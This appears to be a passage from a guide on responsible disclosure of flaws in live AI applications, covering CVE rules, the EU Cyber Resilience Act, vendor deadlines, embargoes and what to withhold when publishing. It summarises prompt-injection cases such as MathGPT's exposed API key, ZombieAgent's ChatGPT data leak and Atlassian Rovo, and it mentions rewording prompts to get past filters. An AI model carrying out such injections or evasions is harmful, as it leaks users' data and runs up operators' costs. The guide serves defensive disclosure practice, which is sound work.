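Under the rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method generally shouldn't count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific fault. New wording that got past MathGPT's prompt filter would therefore probably not merit its own CVE, but the flaw behind the filter, an interpreter that exposed the API key, could.

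Attacks that only run up the bill are harder to classify. Under the rules, brute-force resource exhaustion shouldn't get a CVE, but it can if the product lacks common defences against it. An application that doesn't limit the length of its answers might therefore qualify, though a flood of ordinary questions wouldn't.

A CVE for a hobby site would probably do little good, even if an authority agreed to assign one, because few visitors would look it up. A dated notice on the site explaining what was wrong and what visitors should do would reach more of them.

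### Whether EU law requires a report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could force some vendors to report flaws they would rather keep quiet. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, according to the July issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on disclosure policy.

The Act applies to products with digital elements, such as software that a company sells in the EU. It also covers remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed that processing or had it designed under its responsibility. A paid phone app that sends maths questions to its maker's server would probably fall under the Act, and so would the server. A maths site that people use only in a browser probably wouldn't, and neither would a free site that someone runs as a hobby. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model rented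 from another company, since the app's maker didn't design it.

Even where the Act applies, a researcher's report of a flaw that nobody has exploited doesn't trigger the 24-hour deadline. Reports required under the Act go to the authorities through an official platform, so users won't necessarily see them.

### Fixed deadlines

Many researchers give the vendor a date on which they will publish, whether or not a fix is ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, currently publishes after 90 days. It will cut the wait to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

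Anthropic, which uses Claude to find flaws in other people's software, is moving to shorter disclosure deadlines. For reports made from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

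Both companies argue that a flaw no longer stays secret for long. If one model can find it, another probably can, and an attacker may be using the second model.

All three completed repairs in the table above took more than 30 days, and only ZombieAgent's was finished within 90. But a vendor can switch off an interpreter in minutes, so a 30-day deadline leaves plenty of time to protect users, even if the feature then has to stay off for another two months.

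That argument is less comforting for unpaid maintainers with hundreds of reports to read. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629 (12%). Some of the reports were probably recent, and Anthropic may not hear about every patch. Still, finding flaws no longer seems to be the slow part. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers facing Project Zero's shorter deadlines would eventually "burn out and give up" (quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*).

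OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no strict deadline. OpenAI normally publishes only with the vendor's permission, but makes exceptions if, for example, attackers are exploiting the flaw or the vendor is unresponsive or unlikely to act.

When to publish a flaw in a live AI application should depend mostly on whose data is at risk. A hobbyist who answers emails and has switched off the interpreter should get as much time as they need, because waiting harms nobody. A company that holds other people's data and has stopped replying, as PromptArmor says Atlassian did, should be given a fixed publication date. Either way, the reporter doesn't need to wait the extra 30 days that Anthropic generally leaves between a fix and publishing the details. That delay gives people time to install a patch, but users of a hosted service have nothing to install.

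### Whether prompt injection needs private reports at all

Michael Bargury, a security researcher, argues in mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that private reporting makes sense only for flaws that someone can fix. Blocking one malicious prompt achieves little because researchers often find another the same day, and calling the flaw "fixed" then gives users false confidence. He would have successful injections shared openly and as soon as possible, as defenders do with malware, and keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's design.

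ZombieAgent gives him some support. OpenAI had already stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, which earlier attacks relied on, but Radware found another way to leak data. Radware (2025) says it had reported another ChatGPT flaw, ShadowLeak, only 100 days earlier.

The comparison with malware is imperfect, though, because a malicious prompt has no equivalent of a file hash, a short fingerprint that defenders can share to identify malware without helping attackers. Publishing the prompt's text gives attackers the attack itself, and a small change of wording defeats a filter that looks for an exact match.

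Bargury's distinction is more useful than his comparison. MathGPT's operator could change what the interpreter was able to reach, so it made sense to report that flaw privately. Atlassian was likewise able to fix Rovo by stopping links from running prompts. But if someone finds another way to make a shop's chatbot insult customers, when many are already known, there is little to keep secret and little reason to publish the wording.

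Some vendors openly accept a risk as part of the product. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, from a discussion on the open-source security mailing list oss-security, Dahlman (2026) quoted Cursor's explanation that its agent could read files without confirmation "by design". Users could list files to keep from the agent. After an answer like this, the reporter has no fix to wait for. They should tell the vendor when they plan to publish, then publish an explanation of the risk and any setting that reduces it.

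### Do embargoes still help?

The same discussion began with the broader question of whether embargoes, periods when everyone involved keeps a flaw secret, are still useful. Jeremy Stanley, whose projects were receiving an almost constant stream of AI-assisted reports, was tempted to assume that other people could easily find the same flaws, which might make an embargo pointless. He also worried that maintainers who used public AI services to write patches might leak the flaws through the services' training data.

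Greg Dahlman replied that it depends on how hard the flaw was to find. A small model on a home computer might find one flaw, while finding another might take tens of thousands of dollars' worth of tokens. He also argued that AI had made flaws easier to find without making them equally easy to fix, so abandoning embargoes would only interrupt maintainers more often. As for training data, he noted that the list allows embargoes of at most 14 days, much less time than it takes to train a large model.

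The argument continued in May, in an exchange reproduced in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (ROI AI, 2026). Jacob Bachmeyer pointed out that secrecy takes work and can delay a patch. An attacker who runs the same tool can use the flaw while the maintainers are still keeping it quiet. ROI AI, which posted from a sales address, thought that publishing reports only helped attackers. Bachmeyer suspected that he was arguing with an AI promoting a product, but the objection is fair.

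Embargoes probably help more with closed, hosted applications. An attacker can't run an AI tool over source code they don't have, and searching the live service takes many requests that the operator may notice. Secrecy is still unreliable, since 11 people reported the same flaw in the online shop.

Attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, within 20 hours of the public advisory, according to an April issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). The flaw let anyone run Python on a Langflow server with a single web request, without a login or a prompt injection.

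This is strong evidence against publishing while a service is still vulnerable, since many operators wouldn't have read the advisory within 20 hours. The same attacks are much weaker evidence for a long embargo, because they came after disclosure and so don't show how long the flaw would have stayed secret without it. Publishing is also less dangerous once the operator of a single hosted service has fixed the flaw, because no old copies remain for attackers to find. Until then, every attacker can target the service at the same address.

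### What to leave out when every request costs money

Whoever publishes the flaw has to give users enough information to protect themselves without giving readers a reason to try the attack. How much to reveal depends on whether the flaw is still unfixed and whom it could harm.

| Situation | What to publish |
|---|---|
| The operator has fixed the flaw and someone has retested it | The application's name, the weakness, the repair and the dates |
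| The flaw is open, other people's data is at risk and the deadline has passed | The name, what an attacker could take and how users can protect themselves |
| The flaw is open and threatens only the operator's server or bill | The general weakness, without the name |
| The vendor considers the behaviour intended | The name, the risk, the vendor's answer and any useful settings |

PromptArmor reported that switching off web search didn't stop the attack. This was useful to Rovo's customers because an administrator who had relied on that setting could instead restrict who used Rovo or what it could read. PromptArmor could explain this without printing the hidden instructions.

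If the operator pays for each model call, the writer should withhold the attack text even after the fix, because readers who paste it in will trigger calls whether or not the attack works. The writer should also leave out any input that makes the application do unusually expensive work, since that input might still be expensive to process after the operator has fixed the code injection.

Publishing a working link is worse than publishing the attack text alone, because curious readers may run the attack with one click. loacker's public record includes the attack text and a link that used to run it, with a warning not to use a real account. Atlassian had fixed the flaw by then, and it can easily afford some extra traffic. If such a link still worked on a hobbyist's agent that costs 47 cents per run, 1,000 clicks would cost the hobbyist $470.

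The writer should check screenshots for keys, account names and the application's address. The writer should tell the operator the publication date a few days ahead, so that the operator can lower the spending cap and watch for a rush of odd requests.

A request not to test the site is more persuasive when it gives reasons. MathGPT's notice gave no evidence of the repair, which left curious readers a reason to check for themselves. A better notice might be: "The operator fixed this on 3 March, and the person who found it retested it on 5 March. Please don't try it on the live site. Every request costs the operator money, and you don't have permission to test."

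The writer can then link to a small practice application that readers run on their own computers, with a stub in place of the model and a made-up secret for the injected code to find. It should include the vulnerable and repaired versions, so that readers can see the attack work on one and fail on the other without sending the operator any requests.
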